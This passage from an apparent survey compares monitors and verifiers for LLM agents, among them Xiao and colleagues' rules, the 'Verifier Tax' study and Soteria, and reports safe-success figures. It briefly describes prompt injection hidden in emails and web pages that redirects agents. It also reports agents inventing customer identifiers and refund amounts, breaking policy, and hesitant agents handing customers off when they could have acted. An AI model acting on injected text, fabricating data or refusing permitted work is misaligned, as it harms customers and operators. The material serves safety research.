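| Guardrail of Pandya and colleagues | a trained network | estimate |

Even an exact check covers only what passes through the tools. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which hostile text, hidden in an email or a web page, tries to redirect the agent. Their rules reduced the share of successful attacks from 18% to 5.3%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some of these only distracted it from its task, and others worked through the text of its reply.

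### Whether safe actions add up to finished tasks

As in the satellite study, separate figures for success and violations leave open how far the successful runs and the safe runs overlap. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, therefore measured the overlap directly. Let Rᵢ be 1 if run i completes the task and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the run contains any violation. Over n runs,

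safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

The experiments used τ-bench with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. One version of the agent called its tools without any check. In a second version, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that examined each proposed action. A third version added the policy to the verifier's prompt. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but if the verifier rejected three in a row, the software carried out the last one anyway. A separate program later searched the 2,970 recorded runs for violations.

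| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, verifier with policy | Safe success, verifier with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success stayed below 5% in almost every setting. Yet Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94% of rule-breaking proposals with GPT-OSS-20B in retail. They conclude that the verifier detects violations well but agents can't find a permitted alternative.

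This explanation doesn't fully account for the results. At least 97% of GPT-OSS-20B's successful retail runs with a verifier contained a violation. If each forbidden proposal had an independent 6% chance of getting through, a run would need about 57 of them to have a 97% chance of a violation, but a run allowed at most 45 proposals (15 turns with three attempts each). The forced acceptance after three rejections doesn't explain the gap either, because it occurred in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier.

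More likely, the verifier and the later audit counted different things. In retail, the agent's most common violation was making up a customer's details. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text has trouble telling whether an identifier came from the conversation or was made up by the model. They recommend using an ordinary program that accepts an identifier only if it appeared earlier in the run. Agent-C can impose this kind of condition because its rules can compare a call's arguments with earlier results.

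The experiment provides little evidence about shields in the strict sense, because its verifier is a prompted model that can misjudge an action, and its software sometimes carries out an action that the verifier has rejected three times. The agents were also weak, completing at most 29% of tasks even when violations didn't count as failures. Rejections alone did not lower the success rate much, since runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

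The verifier's overhead, the "tax" in the title, is clearer. Compared with the unchecked agent, the versions with a verifier called the model 1.6 to 2.2 times as often and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. ContrAgent, which checks calls with automata, added a median of 0.135 seconds per task and lowered success on permitted tasks by only one point.

A safe success rate also depends on which rules count, so it is hard to interpret without the list of rules. In a second test, Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service conversations against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When all four attempts also had to be free of violations, the rate was 0% in all three domains. Most of the drop came from a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the rates were 59%,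 26% and 19%. The measure gives this breach of style the same weight as an unauthorized refund.

### Why blocking alone can strand an agent

A monitor that checks one call at a time can keep an agent safe without stopping it from making its task impossible. Suppose a shop allows only one change to each order, and a customer wants a different lamp and a different rug. The agent changes the lamp, which breaks no rule. When it tries to change the rug, the monitor correctly blocks the call, and the agent can no longer complete the task. It should have put both changes into a single call. A winning region for the safety rule would not have helped, because the agent could always obey the rule.

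Blocking also doesn't help when a rule requires an action, such as reading back every file after writing it, or when an agent fails because it is too hesitant. In one retail test, an unguarded agent gathered everything it needed for an exchange, then transferred the customer to a person instead of making it.

One remedy is to work out a whole plan before the first tool call and check that it obeys the rules. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the plan and a theorem prover to check it.

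The Soteria system begins with rules for a whole domain. A language model drafts formulas from the written policy, and people then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the formulas and adding missing ones. This took a few hours per domain and produced 24 formulas for an airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for a mixed set of office and computer tasks. One airline formula requires the agent, before cancelling a reservation, to confirm that the passenger has not yet flown on it. Another requires that the amount of a refund come from the agent's earlier lookup of the reservation, which rules out an invented amount. The designers also write a contract for each tool that specifies its required input and the guarantees on its result.

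When a request arrives, the planning model writes a plan as a flowchart. For "cancel my reservation", a first draft might look up the reservation, calculate the time since booking, cancel if it is at most 24 hours and otherwise decline. For every path through the chart and every result that the tool contracts allow, the theorem prover checks that each tool receives valid input, the plan can't get stuck, and the formulas are obeyed. This draft fails because it reaches the cancellation without checking whether the passenger has flown. The prover's report goes back to the planning model, which can revise the plan up to eight times.

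Reusable sub-plans for common procedures make the proofs easier. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no plan passes completely, Soteria continues with the best one it has.

A second model then carries out the plan. It sees the remaining part of the flowchart, which shrinks as results arrive, but may depart from the chart. A monitor checks every call against the formulas and blocks violations. After a block, the model can return to the chart to find the next permitted step, whereas an agent with only an error message would have to guess.

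### What Soteria achieved

The rules stayed fixed while the tasks changed, a condition that the experiments with shielded learning hardly tested. The 24 airline formulas covered 50 different requests, the 33 retail formulas covered 114, and the 41 others covered 43. Soteria had no violations across all 207 tasks and four models. The comparison included an unguarded agent with the policy in its prompt, a guardrail based on a judging model, a monitor based on behavioural contracts, and AgentSpec, none of which avoided violations in more than 93% of runs. The table gives Soteria's safe success rate, followed by that of the best competitor.

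| Model | Airline | Retail | Office and computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% / 50% | 35% / 20% | 12% / 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% / 36% | 46% / 39% | 16% / 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% / 30% | 56% / 32% | 9% / 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% / 56% | 90% / 47% | 19% / 12% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The largest is for Claude Opus 4.6 in retail, where much of the improvement came from the model no longer failing to act. In tasks that required a change to the database, it made the change only 57% of the time without guardrails and 100% of the time with Soteria.

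On the office and computer tasks, Soteria raised the rate of safe success but completed fewer tasks overall. It completed 19% of them, while the unguarded Opus agent completed 30% if violations are ignored. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the violations matter. Many of them concerned checking files before and after writing, which a user might gladly skip for a harmless draft.

He and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks to find out which ones mattered. The first row below shows the unguarded agent from the main comparison.

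| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | GPT-5.4-mini: no violation | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 34% | 64% | 28% | 58% |
| Unchecked plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| Plan checked by the prover | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| With the monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

Formally checking the plans added at most 2 points to safe success. The monitor added 10 points for one model and 24 for the other, because blocking a violation gives the agent a chance to complete the task properly. He and colleagues did not test the monitor without a plan, so the experiment can't show how much the plan helps an agent recover from a block. The argument that looking ahead avoids dead ends is sound, but these airline tasks are only weak evidence for it. The best comparison is AgentSpec, which monitors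 without a plan and reached 50% and 36%. However, AgentSpec also let violations through, so the missing plan is not its only difference from Soteria.

Chance may account for part of the smaller gains. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three revisions per plan to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% safe success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The difference in violations was much clearer, with none in any of Soteria's five repetitions and at least one in about 9% of AgentSpec's runs.

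Planning also raises the cost of conversations, because Soteria makes a new plan whenever the customer writes. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 for the unguarded agent. For the office and computer tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent because it wasted fewer steps.

The record of no violations depends on two kinds of assurance. For prohibitions, the monitor blocks the forbidden call whether or not the model follows its plan. For duties, such as reading back a file, the checked plan contains the required step, but the model may depart from the plan, and the monitor detects a missed duty only when the task ends. Soteria has a stricter mode that permits only the steps in a fully checked plan, but it also refuses harmless extras, such as looking up a second reservation on request. Even then, the prover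 checks only that the plan obeys the rules, not that it does what the customer asked, so a plan that declines every request could pass.

All of this assumes that the tool contracts are accurate. If a tool returns a result that its contract excludes, Soteria stops the run, because the proofs about the plan no longer apply.

As with SafeTap, the formulas used to count violations are the ones the monitor enforces. He and colleagues also corrected wrongly encoded formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is good practice, but it means that the 100% applies to the corrected list. An airline that wrote its formulas in a few hours and deployed them immediately would start with an uncorrected list.
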